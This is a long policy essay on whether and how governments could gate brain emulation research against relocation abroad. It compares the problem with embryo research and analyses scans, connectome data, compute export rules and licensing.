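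In *Circumvention Tourism* (2012), Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen argues that some prohibitions should follow citizens abroad. If a state forbids an act because it gravely wrongs somebody, the act wrongs the victim just as much in another country, so the state should not excuse citizens who travel to do it. Female genital cutting is the clearest case, and Britain and other countries prosecute people who take girls abroad for it. The argument is weaker for assisted suicide, where the person most affected has chosen to go. For fertility treatment, its strength depends on why the home country has its rule.

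Taupitz gives a legal reason for restraint. Morality may be universal, but a state's duty to protect does not apply abroad in the same way as at home. States can pursue some wrongs everywhere because all states recognise them as wrongs, but they have no such agreement about embryos in a dish. Critics of the Stem Cell Act accused Germany of double standards, since it leaves foreigners to do what it forbids and then uses the cells. Taupitz replies that producing something and using it are morally different, and that fertility treatment in Germany already relies on destructive embryo research done elsewhere. This is a fair defence of using existing cell lines, but it would not excuse a German scientist who ordered a new one.

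Charges of ethics dumping, a term the European Commission popularised, shift attention to the country that receives the work, often a poorer one. A 2018 casebook on ethics dumping, edited by Doris Schroeder and colleagues, includes a chapter on experiments on primates. Such experiments declined in the European Union, where the rules are tight, while they increased in places with less regulation. The two trends do not prove that European rules drove the experiments abroad. The animals had no say in where the experiments took place, and neither would an emulated mouse.

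The charge is strongest when local people bear risks for the benefit of foreigners. It applies less well to the baby born through spindle transfer in Mexico, because the parents were Jordanian and the doctor who led the work came from New York. The charge can also be patronising when it treats any looser rule in a poorer country as a failure of oversight rather than a decision. The Regulatory Review reports that Sanjay Soni, a South African scholar, thinks his country's ethics guidelines on gene editing strike a good balance and that others should copy them. A government that permits an experiment after considering the evidence is in a different position from one whose committees never examined it.

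### When the party at risk is created abroad

Pennings's argument is persuasive when adults disagree about how to live and their choices mainly affect themselves. It is weaker when the dispute is about harm to someone else. Unlike the patients who travel, a child born from an edited embryo cannot consent to the risk. The host country's approval cannot replace the child's consent, though it carries some weight if the host has looked after the child's interests.

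Cohen's argument fits this case better, but it faces a difficulty he has discussed in other work, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. A person who would not exist without a particular act can hardly complain that it left them worse off, unless their life is not worth living. The welfare of the future child is therefore a poor reason to forbid some kinds of fertility treatment, because under a ban that child would never have been born.

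The problem has less force once there is a being who could be treated better or worse. He Jiankui could have implanted the same embryos without editing them, so the twins can reasonably say that he exposed them to an unnecessary risk. A laboratory that runs an emulated animal in pain could run the same emulation without the pain. The claim that the animal would not otherwise exist may excuse creating it, but does not excuse how the laboratory treats it afterwards.

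The home state can also have an interest in protecting a being created abroad. Britain and the United States prosecute their citizens for sexually abusing children abroad, although the victims may never have had any connection with either country. In these cases the state takes responsibility for its own people's conduct. Taupitz's point still applies, because nearly every country condemns child abuse, whereas governments disagree about embryos and have barely begun to consider emulated minds. It would be hard to justify imprisoning someone for an act that was lawful where it happened while it remains unclear whether the act had a victim. A government needs a much weaker reason to refuse money or market access, because it is only declining to help.

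## Which parts of a brain emulation project can move abroad?

The laboratory work in a brain emulation project is hard to move abroad, but the data it produces can cross a border easily. A team could film a mouse's neurons in one country, scan its brain in a second and run the model on rented computers in a third. A review gate in one of these countries would stop only the step done there.

### From a living brain to a running model

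Zanichelli and colleagues divide a project into three tasks: recording the brain's activity, mapping its wiring and building the model. Recording has to come first, because mapping destroys the brain. To record, researchers usually alter an animal's neurons genetically so that they light up when active, fit a window into its skull and film the neurons through a microscope that typically costs more than $500,000. In mice they can film about a million of the brain's 70 million neurons. Most of the rest are too deep to film, because light scatters too much to give a clear picture below about 1.5 millimetres.

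To map the wiring, the researchers kill the animal, preserve its brain with chemicals and cut it into extremely thin slices. They photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them. People correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome. Modellers write equations for each neuron, use the connectome to link them, and adjust the settings until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Finally they run the model, ideally with a virtual body.

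For a mouse, these steps differ greatly in how easily they could move:

| Step | What it needs | How easily it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | Live animals, surgery and specialised microscopes | With difficulty |
| Preserving and slicing the brain | Skilled technicians | Fairly easily, since preserved tissue can travel |
| Imaging | About 20 electron microscopes for several years | With great difficulty |
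| Tracing and proofreading | Computers, and people at screens | Easily, if the team compresses the images |
| Fitting the model | The connectome, the recordings and a few specialists | Easily |
| Running a simple model | About 20 advanced chips | Very easily |

Compression matters because the images are so large. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole mouse brain would take up about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Sending that much data over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about two and a half years. The best compression methods can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing, which would cut the transfer to about a week.

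### Worm, fly, mouse and human

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the project's findings, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms. For example, scientists have had a map of the 300 or so neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, and a computer chip of that time could have run a simple model of them. But nobody has recorded more than about half of the neurons at once, partly because the worm twists too quickly for tracking software to follow.

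The table combines the project's figures with those its leader, Schons, gives in *Building Brains on a Computer*. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that runs most modern AI.

| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 300 | About 140,000 in the brain | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Largest detailed map | The whole animal, about ten times | The whole brain and nerve cord | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | 1 mm³, less than 0.0001% of the brain |
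| Cost of a whole map | About $5 million for the first | About $14 million at recent prices | $100 million to $21 billion | About $100 billion for the first |
| Imaging with electron microscopes | Done | Done | 20 microscopes for four or five years | 30,000 microscopes for ten years |
| Hardware for a simple model | One chip from the 1980s | One GPU | About 20 GPUs | About 20,000 GPUs |

The worm and fly costs are the number of neurons multiplied by the average cost of reconstructing each one, which was about $16,500 for the first worm and is now about $100 for small animals. Schons expects reconstructing another fly to cost only a few hundred thousand dollars if software takes over nearly all the proofreading. He extrapolates the human cost simply by multiplying the mouse cost by 1,000.

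The range for the mouse is wide because the estimates have changed quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. By Schons's account, the trust expected proofreading to cost another $7 billion to $21 billion and the whole project to take up to 17 years. He now thinks a complete map could be made in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

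He bases this optimism on three advances. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue with a gel, so that a light microscope can show connections that once required an electron microscope. E11 Bio, a non-profit, labels neurons with combinations of proteins that help software recognise which pieces belong to the same cell. Google's tracing program, PATHFINDER, made proofreading 84 times as productive in a test on high-quality images.

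If PATHFINDER did as well on a whole mouse brain, it would reduce Wellcome's proofreading estimate to between $83 million and $250 million. A smaller share of the budget could then move abroad, because proofreaders can work anywhere with a screen, while imaging is much harder to move. Proofreading accounted for more than 95% of the cost in 2023, but after the reduction, imaging would account for roughly half or more. Schons also doubts that AI can speed up the whole project as much as it speeds up tracing, because the chemistry and microscopy would still take time.

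He guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. A fly or zebrafish emulation could come within three to eight years. A government deciding at what stage to require approval therefore has to plan first for flies and zebrafish, whose models are the easiest to move abroad.

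### Compute

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fly model can run on a single GPU, a mouse model on a small cluster and a human model on a machine comparable to those that train the most advanced AI. These estimates rely on some large simplifications and cover only running a finished model, because the compute needed to fit one varies too much to predict.

The report considers two kinds of model. In the simpler kind, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The more complex kind divides each neuron into five compartments and lets its connections strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Neither allows lasting changes in these connections, so neither could form new memories. Both leave out brain cells other than neurons, and chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits behave. The estimates also assume that the links between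 chips don't slow the model down, which may not be true for large brains.

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a mouse brain vary, even for simple models. The report gives about 0.1 petaflops, or 100 trillion calculations per second. The accompanying website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives 5 to 10 petaflops. Both sources give a memory requirement of 1 to 2 terabytes, which is often the tighter limit. A leading GPU in 2025 had 288 gigabytes, so memory alone would require four to seven of them.

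The greater uncertainty is how much biological detail an emulation needs. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that running a human brain might take from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations per second, depending on the level of detail required. If a faithful mouse emulation needs hundreds of compartments per neuron, or a model of its molecules, only the owners of very large clusters will be able to run one, and compute will be much easier to police. If simple neuron models are enough, almost any university will have the hardware.

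Researchers in China have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. A Fudan University team ran its model on 14,012 GPUs, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A limit based only on the number of neurons would cover both models, even though neither copies a particular person's brain at the level of neurons. Both teams inferred the wiring from MRI scans, which are far too coarse to show single cells.

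The Shenzhen machine would also fall outside a rule that counted only GPUs, because it uses a different type of processor. A team that is willing to wait can also use less hardware. If the model fits in memory, a cluster with a tenth of the processing power could run it at roughly a tenth of the speed. If an emulation can suffer, running it slowly may not reduce its suffering, since it would go through the same experiences over a longer period.

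Large computing clusters are concentrated in a few countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. This concentration would help governments keep track of human emulations. It would help little with mouse emulations, because a team can rent a few servers with 20 GPUs in many countries. Fly emulations need even less computing power. The simulations in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) were based on a published fly connectome and ran on a shared academic computing network.

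AI developers have already used foreign data centres to get around restrictions on hardware. American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, but in 2025 they did not generally stop Chinese companies from renting those chips elsewhere. That June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They loaded their training data onto rented servers with American chips and planned to take the resulting AI model home. An emulation team could also take its data to rented servers abroad, unless the host country required the servers' owners to check what customers were running.

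### Data

On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the map and linked to the dataset. Two days later Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a model based on it steering a fly through the video game *Minecraft*. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the map took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading, and that Smith worked alone with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Other people soon connected the map to *Doom*, the rhythm game *Beat Saber* and a robot.

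Some onlookers were uneasy, and one compared the treatment of the virtual fly to torture. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these models are not conscious. He examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not carry signals all the way from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly, for example, had learned one track and made little use of what it saw. He may be too confident in ruling out consciousness, but these models are weak sentience candidates by Birch's standard. A living fly meets that standard because of its behaviour, which most of these demonstrations do not reproduce from the fly's own wiring.

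The speed at which the map spread matters more for regulation than these particular models do. Nobody could now withdraw the map, because anyone who downloaded it can make more perfect copies, and no authority has a list of everyone who has one. A court could order Janelia to take down the dataset, but that would not delete copies already saved in other countries.

A finished connectome is also far smaller than the images used to make it. At 20 bytes per connection, the fly brain's 50 million or so connections would fill one gigabyte. A mouse brain at the connection density Zanichelli and colleagues give would have about 220 billion connections, or 4.4 terabytes, which would fit on a single hard drive. Embryonic stem cells also outlast the embryo they came from, but a laboratory has to keep them alive and ship them, so Germany can require an import permit. Border officials have no comparable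 chance to stop a connectome sent over the internet.

A connectome alone is not enough for an emulation, because it leaves out the exact strength of the connections and how long signals take to cross them. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, worked around this by giving every neuron in a fly model the same properties and scaling all the connections by a single number. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the feeding circuits much as it does in a living fly. The model imitated this one simple behaviour, but the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain.

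Recordings of brain activity can supply some of what is missing, so a laboratory that keeps its recordings private has more control over who can build a good emulation than one that publishes them. The most useful recordings come from an animal whose brain the researchers later map. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then scanned the same brain. The work took hundreds of attempts and cost more than $10 million. But researchers in this field often share their data. The zebrafish team has published a benchmark that lets others test their models against the recordings, and public archives already hold about 100,000 hours of neural data from animals and people.

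If teams kept their brain maps secret, outsiders could not check them, and each laboratory would have to kill and scan its own animals. A rule requiring secrecy might therefore increase animal suffering in order to prevent suffering in software that may not feel anything. The case for withholding data is strongest for mammals, because it is more plausible that their emulations could suffer and because few laboratories could afford to repeat the scan.

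### Teams

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the total is probably no more than 5,000 even when people in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. Schons adds that much of their skill comes from years of hands-on training, so a country that bought the microscopes would still need people who knew how to use them.

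Few gene-editing researchers appear to have moved for looser rules, but Nikos Logothetis, a prominent brain researcher, left Germany after a long dispute over animal experiments. He was a director of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, where he studied perception in monkeys. His department developed ways to scan a whole brain while recording from single neurons, according to *Prof. Dr. Nikos K. Logothetis*, a profile by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. Emulating a mammal's brain would require data of this kind.

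In September 2014 animal rights activists began a campaign against Nikos Logothetis, and the public saw footage of monkeys at his institute with electrodes implanted in their brains. He gave up experiments on monkeys in Tübingen the following year. In 2018 prosecutors charged him with breaking animal protection law, and the Max Planck Society removed some of his responsibilities before a court dropped the case. The main neuroscience societies in the United States and Europe jointly criticised Max Planck's treatment of him.

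In January 2020 Logothetis announced that he would move his research to China. Several colleagues and their families would go with him, according to *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020) from Speaking of Research, a group that had campaigned in his support. The news page of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics mentions the sharp attacks on his animal experiments in its report of his departure. Toliver's *German Experimenter Dumps Ethics, Will Test on Live Monkey Brains in China*, from the animal rights organisation PETA, accuses him of trying to dodge public scrutiny.

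These accounts agree that the controversy mattered, but not on whether he deserved it. Germany had not banned research on monkeys, but his move still resembles jurisdiction shopping because he could expect less opposition in China. If the campaign stopped experiments in Tübingen and led him to carry out as many in Shanghai, it spared no monkeys overall. Nobody appears to have published the numbers needed to check this.

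Logothetis also had somewhere to go in China, as co-director of a new primate research centre in Shanghai with the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recruitment of Infrastructure Personnel at The International Center for Primate Brain Research* (2021) shows that the centre was hiring scientists, engineers and technicians a year after his announcement. He was still a director there in January 2026, when the academy gave him an award for international cooperation, as the CAS Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology's *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence* (2026) reports.

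A move like this is slow and conspicuous because a team that studies monkeys needs buildings, animals, surgeons and a host government willing to pay. A team that only builds and runs models needs none of these, so its members could relocate with their laptops or, more simply, stay at home and rent computers abroad. Running the emulations, the work a welfare gate is meant to control, is therefore the easiest part of the project to move.

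### Where the embryo comparison breaks

Embryo research has physical limits that emulation lacks. At Schons's figure of 20 GPUs for a simple mouse model, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could run 5,000 copies at once. The operator would need only one original and could start more copies in other countries the same day. If regulators in one country shut down the copies there, the others would keep running.

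Emulation also makes it harder to say where an experiment takes place. When John Zhang's team used donor mitochondria to conceive a baby, the embryo had to be taken to Mexico and a woman had to be there for the transfer. The operator of an emulation could sit in London, work for a company registered in Delaware and use a server in Malaysia. Each government could plausibly argue that another was responsible.

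An emulation can also be run without producing anything outsiders would notice. He Jiankui's experiment produced children, but a team that ran an emulated mouse in distress could delete it afterwards and leave nothing for a doctor, journalist or inspector to find. An insider might still report abuse, and scientists usually want to publish their work, but a company that used emulations to test products might have no reason to.

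Large scans are much easier to notice. Mapping a mouse brain would take about 20 electron microscopes at least four years. Each microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that only a handful of facilities have enough of the fastest kinds for such a project. Scanning a human brain would need buildings on the scale of a semiconductor factory. X-ray scanning, another possible method, relies on synchrotrons, very large particle accelerators shared by many research groups. By contrast, a fertility clinic already has most of the equipment needed to edit an embryo.

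Scientists may eventually not need this rare equipment. In 2025 a team used expansion microscopy to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours on an ordinary laboratory light microscope. At that speed, imaging a whole mouse brain would take one microscope about 370 years, compared with 80 years for a fast electron microscope. But light microscopes are far cheaper and more common, and researchers are already developing faster ones. A project that shared the work among dozens of laboratories would be hard to distinguish from ordinary neuroscience.

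Wang and colleagues avoided mapping by training an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of activity from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The network could predict how the neurons would respond to new videos. Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation rather than an emulation, because it imitates the neurons' output without copying their wiring. It covers only one part of the brain, and there is little reason to think it feels anything. But a team that extended the method to a whole brain would not need electron microscopes.

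Even if every large scan remained easy to detect, this would help regulators only for a limited time. Once one laboratory publishes the complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, teams in every other country can start from it without scanning a brain themselves.

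## How could an emulation gate withstand relocation?

A government that wanted a gate would have to attach it to something it could control. A brain emulation project has four such points: the tissue and scanners, the release of data, large amounts of compute, and the people and institutions involved. Different points suit emulations of different species, and a team's move abroad weakens each point in a different way.

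| Point of attachment | Species it can cover | Who would enforce it | How moving abroad weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and scanning | Mice and humans; too late for worms and flies | Animal research inspectors, tissue regulators, owners of large microscope facilities | The team scans elsewhere, and one published foreign map ends the control |
| Release of brain data | Species without a public map | Funders, data archives, journals | Any foreign archive can release the data to everyone |
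| Large compute | Humans, and mice in large numbers | Cloud providers, chip exporters, trade officials | The team rents where nobody checks, or stays below the threshold |
| People and institutions | All species, including flies | A licensing authority, employers, funders | People emigrate and start new companies |

### Scans and data

Scanning is the easiest step to police because it needs rare equipment and, in many countries, a permit for the animal experiment. Whoever issues the permit could ask what the laboratory will do with the resulting brain map. But this control may soon be useless for zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues report that laboratories have imaged several whole larval brains in enough detail to show single connections and are now proofreading the results. The mouse is probably the first species for which a gate on scanning could still make much difference.

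Most brain maps serve ordinary neuroscience, so refusing to allow scans would be a crude way to protect emulations. A permit could instead set conditions on the data, such as requiring the laboratory to share its map only with teams that agree to submit any emulation for review. That agreement would bind a foreign team that signed it, but not someone who got a copy from that team.

Laboratories could also publish the map but make users apply for the recordings of brain activity. The same rule could cover data on how a brain responds when researchers switch particular neurons on or off, which Zanichelli and colleagues say modellers often need as well. This would make accurate emulations harder, but it would not prevent rough ones. The fly model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* used only a published map and the standard settings of an earlier model.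 The virtual fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources, but reached only 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections between neurons. But only 7 of the 15 pathways they tested behaved as expected from living flies.

### What can compute rules detect?

Governments have written most of their compute rules with military uses and dangerous AI in mind. These rules rely on customer checks, export controls and reporting thresholds, all of which an emulation gate could also use.

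The US Commerce Department (2024) proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the measure as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and no final version appears to have followed. Some customer checks are now a condition of exporting chips instead. Since January 2026, officials have been able to approve exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, as PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains. Under the rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and exporters must list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places.

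Providers can use such checks to identify a customer, but not to find out what the customer is running. A provider could ask for proof of approval before renting out servers for an emulation, but a dishonest customer would describe the job as something else.

US export controls long had a gap for rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give the bureau explicit power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

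In November the Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of the gap by regulation. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since the 19th. It requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. Renting through a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid the rule, because the headquarters of the ultimate parent company counts too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count as one, and that the rule also applies if a centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips.

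"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American government's measure of a chip's computing power. The January rule covers chips that score just under 21,000, so the limit is about 570 of them. At Schons's estimate of about 20 chips for a simple mouse model, a Chinese company could run roughly 28 emulated mice in a foreign data centre before reaching the limit. A simple human model would need about 20,000 chips, or 35 times the limit. A company with British or American owners would face no such limit.

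Processing power is also a poor measure for an emulation threshold, because memory is often the tighter limit. The threshold should count memory and the speed of the links between chips as well, or a team could stay below it by using slower chips with plenty of memory.

Reporting duties for AI developers usually depend on the size and purpose of a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose AI models and access to the models themselves. It can fine their providers €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). But the law firm Steptoe says that, under the EU's guidance, a model counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. An emulated mouse could not generate any of these, so it would fall outside the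 definition however large the emulation was.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). If a state added a gate for emulations, Congress might override it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. A bill revised in November would instead set a federal floor, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A floor would suit a gate better because it would set a minimum everywhere and let states go further.

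None of these measures would reveal an emulated fly. Ye (*FPGAFly*, 2026) ran a model of a male fly's whole nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on one low-cost reprogrammable chip. The chip took an average of 87 milliseconds to calculate 100 milliseconds of activity, so the model could keep up with a living fly. No cloud provider would check the identity of a researcher who owns such a chip, and one chip is far below the export threshold.

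The model would not trigger a reporting threshold either. Ye took the wiring from a published map and trained only a separate program that used the fly's neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Even if regulators counted the operations needed to run the model, it would take about 190,000 years to reach 10²³. The chip updates each neuron 10,000 times a second, which at roughly ten operations per update is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations a second.

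Lowering the thresholds enough to cover an emulated fly brain would also cover a large part of the AI industry. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) notes that the fly connectome has fewer neurons and connections than many artificial networks in commercial use.

### Licensing people and institutions

A gate for fly emulations therefore has to rely on people and institutions. Birch's licensing scheme would cover companies that try to create sentience candidates and those whose work carries even a small risk of creating them. A country could extend it to universities and require approval for each new species, regardless of the size of the computer.

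The authority could set different requirements for different species. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, but he classes insect larvae and nematode worms as investigation priorities, a lower category for animals that do not yet qualify as candidates but might after further research. He also wants more research on young vertebrates, which matters here because the detailed zebrafish maps come from larvae. The authority could ask teams only to register models of worms and larvae, and reserve full review for models of adult flies and mice.

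The American chip rule suggests how a licence could follow a company abroad. If the duty to hold a licence depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, a company can't escape it by opening a subsidiary or renting foreign servers. The founders could still emigrate and start a new company, but they might lose grants, partners and customers at home. Those same ties give governments some influence over biomedical researchers abroad. Graduate students working on laptops have less to lose, and no authority would find all of them.

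These limits are a reason to combine measures. A licence could cover every species, with conditions on mammal scans while few laboratories can make them. Compute checks could cover human models and large numbers of mouse models.

### How should the rules be written?

The gate should cover private as well as public funding. When the United States restricted federal funding for stem cell research, donors paid for much of the work, and federal conditions did not apply to it. Private teams already work on emulation. One of them, Eon Systems, acknowledges in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that it relied heavily on a connectome and brain models from the wider research community. A condition on public grants could bind the academics who made the connectome but not the company that used it.

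A second rule is to define the trigger by what a system does rather than how it was made, which would avoid the gap that cloning exposed in British embryo law. But outward behaviour alone is not enough to define the trigger. Two weeks after Eon announced its virtual fly, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton trained a network based on a worm's connectome to control a fly's virtual body, according to The Transmitter. The body moved like a fly's even though the network was not modelled on a fly's brain. Birch also warns that designers who know the criteria for sentience may build systems to meet them.

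He suggests looking at a system's inner workings. He would treat lab-grown brain tissue as a sentience candidate if it had a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. A gate could apply a test like this to systems that aren't copied from a brain, and cover direct copies automatically.

John Zhang's team prepared an embryo in New York and had it implanted in Mexico, so each country could judge only part of the procedure. An emulation authority should count all the work one team directs as a single project, wherever the scanning, modelling and running take place. The chip rule already adds linked data centres together. Doing the same for emulations would stop a company from presenting 1,000 copies of an emulated mouse as ten small projects in ten countries.

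Teams are less likely to leave if they can lawfully continue their work at home, as embryologists in Britain could after Parliament allowed mitochondrial replacement for limited uses. An emulation authority could publish a list of the evidence it wants from applicants and set deadlines for its own decisions. It might let a team start running a fly model after 30 days if the authority had not objected, but require explicit approval for a mouse model.

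Because He Jiankui got so far with a forged ethics form, the authority should also verify approvals independently. Laboratories should not choose their own panels, and each panel should publish its decisions and confirm them directly to the cloud provider or scanning facility. When American officials opened chip sales to China, they required an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the country, rather than relying on paperwork alone.

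A country should recognise foreign reviews that are as good as its own. In 2025 Germany's cut-off date stopped a German-Israeli project from using cells descended from a newer American line, however good the American laboratory's ethical review had been. For emulations, the home authority could ask whether the foreign panel is independent, can refuse projects and publishes its decisions. If so, a team that moved there would still face proper review. Other governments would also have a reason to set up such panels, since their scientists could then join international projects more easily.

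The law should also protect people who report breaches. About 60 people who were not part of He Jiankui's gene-editing trial knew of it or suspected it, and none is known to have told a Chinese regulator. Insiders matter even more in emulation, because a deleted model leaves no evidence. A named office should take confidential reports from any country, and the law should forbid employers and funders from punishing people who make them. Foreign students need this protection most, since they could lose their visa if they lose their post.

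### When does a gate reduce harm?

Even a well-designed gate will drive some projects abroad. Suppose 10 projects would each cause one unit of harm at home. The gate stops all 10, but 3 restart abroad, where looser conditions double the harm each one causes. Total harm falls from 10 units to 6. The general formula is:

harm prevented = harm stopped at home × (1 − leakage × relative harm)

A gate reduces total harm only if leakage times relative harm is below 1. Leakage is the share of blocked projects that move abroad, and relative harm is the harm a project causes abroad divided by the harm it would have caused at home. Suppose a gate blocks 10 projects that would each have caused 1 unit of harm at home, and 3 of them move abroad, where each causes 2 units. Leakage is 0.3 and relative harm is 2, so their product is 0.6. The projects that moved cause 6 units of harm instead of the original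 10, so the gate prevents 4 units.

Copying makes this test harder to pass. If each team that moved abroad ran 50 times as many emulated mice as before, a leakage of 2% would cancel the gate's benefit. A government should therefore try to reduce the relative harm of the projects that move, as well as their number, for example by persuading likely host countries to require virtual painkillers and limit copies.

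A stricter gate can fail the test that a milder one passes. Suppose 20 projects would each cause one unit of harm if nobody intervened. A moderate gate refuses 10, of which 3 restart abroad with twice the harm. It lets the other 10 continue at home under conditions that cut each project's harm to 0.2 units. A ban stops all 20 at home, but more teams move abroad because they have no lawful way to continue at home.

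| Policy | Harm at home | Harm abroad | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Moderate gate, 3 projects restart abroad | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Ban, 6 projects restart abroad | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Ban, 11 projects restart abroad | 0 | 22 | 22 |

If 11 projects restart abroad, leakage is 0.55 and the product is 1.1, so the ban is worse than having no gate. If only 6 do, the product is 0.6 and the ban passes the test, but it still leaves more harm than the moderate gate. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum, and before tightening a gate, a government should also compare the tighter gate with its current one.

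All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A licensing authority could at least follow up on the projects it refuses and record which ones reappear elsewhere.

### Does open data make a gate futile?

This objection is largely right for flies. The map can no longer be withdrawn, and Ye has published the code for running it on one chip, so a hobbyist can run a fly emulation at home without telling anyone.

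Still, open data doesn't exempt a university or company from a licensing law, and organisations with staff, grants and customers have reasons to obey one. Openness can also spread precautions. The groups that publish fly models could adapt Sandberg's idea of painless models and switch off the pain-sensing neurons by default. Users could switch them back on, but someone who wants a simulated fly to play a video game has little reason to do so.

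The objection is premature for mammals, since no laboratory has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from a careers charity, considers it an advantage that scientists will probably emulate simple organisms first, because this gives society some time to prepare. Open fly data has already given such a warning. Governments that want conditions on mouse data need to set them before the first complete map appears, which may happen within five years.

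### Would careless countries take the lead?

A gate slows teams in the country that adopts it, while teams elsewhere can press ahead. This worry is more serious for human emulation than for fly emulation, because some researchers think the order in which technologies arrive could matter a great deal. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting near Oxford where thirty researchers discussed, among other questions, whether faster progress on emulation might reduce the dangers of advanced AI, since software based on human brains might share human values. Anyone who believes this will see a harm in delay that the calculation above leaves out. 80,000 Hours is less sure that acceleration would be good, because the same research could help people build less safe kinds of AI.

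The objection also overlooks that a strict country can put pressure on others if it controls an essential supply. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, is considering import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. But the United States is acting for national security, and it is hard to imagine any government risking a trade dispute over emulated mice.

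A quick and predictable gate is a more realistic answer to relocation. If review takes a month and most teams pass with conditions, a rival country gains little by waiving review. If review takes years and usually ends in refusal, the objection that teams will move abroad is much stronger, and a ban could do more harm than having no gate.

### Can such a small field govern itself?

The field has fewer than 500 people, many of whom know one another and can respond quickly. Brunton's team, for example, posted its hybrid of worm and fly in reply to Eon's claim to have "uploaded" a fly. The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on emulation, already calls for oversight mechanisms before anyone needs them. It invites public comment and could become a code of practice sooner than a legislature could write one.

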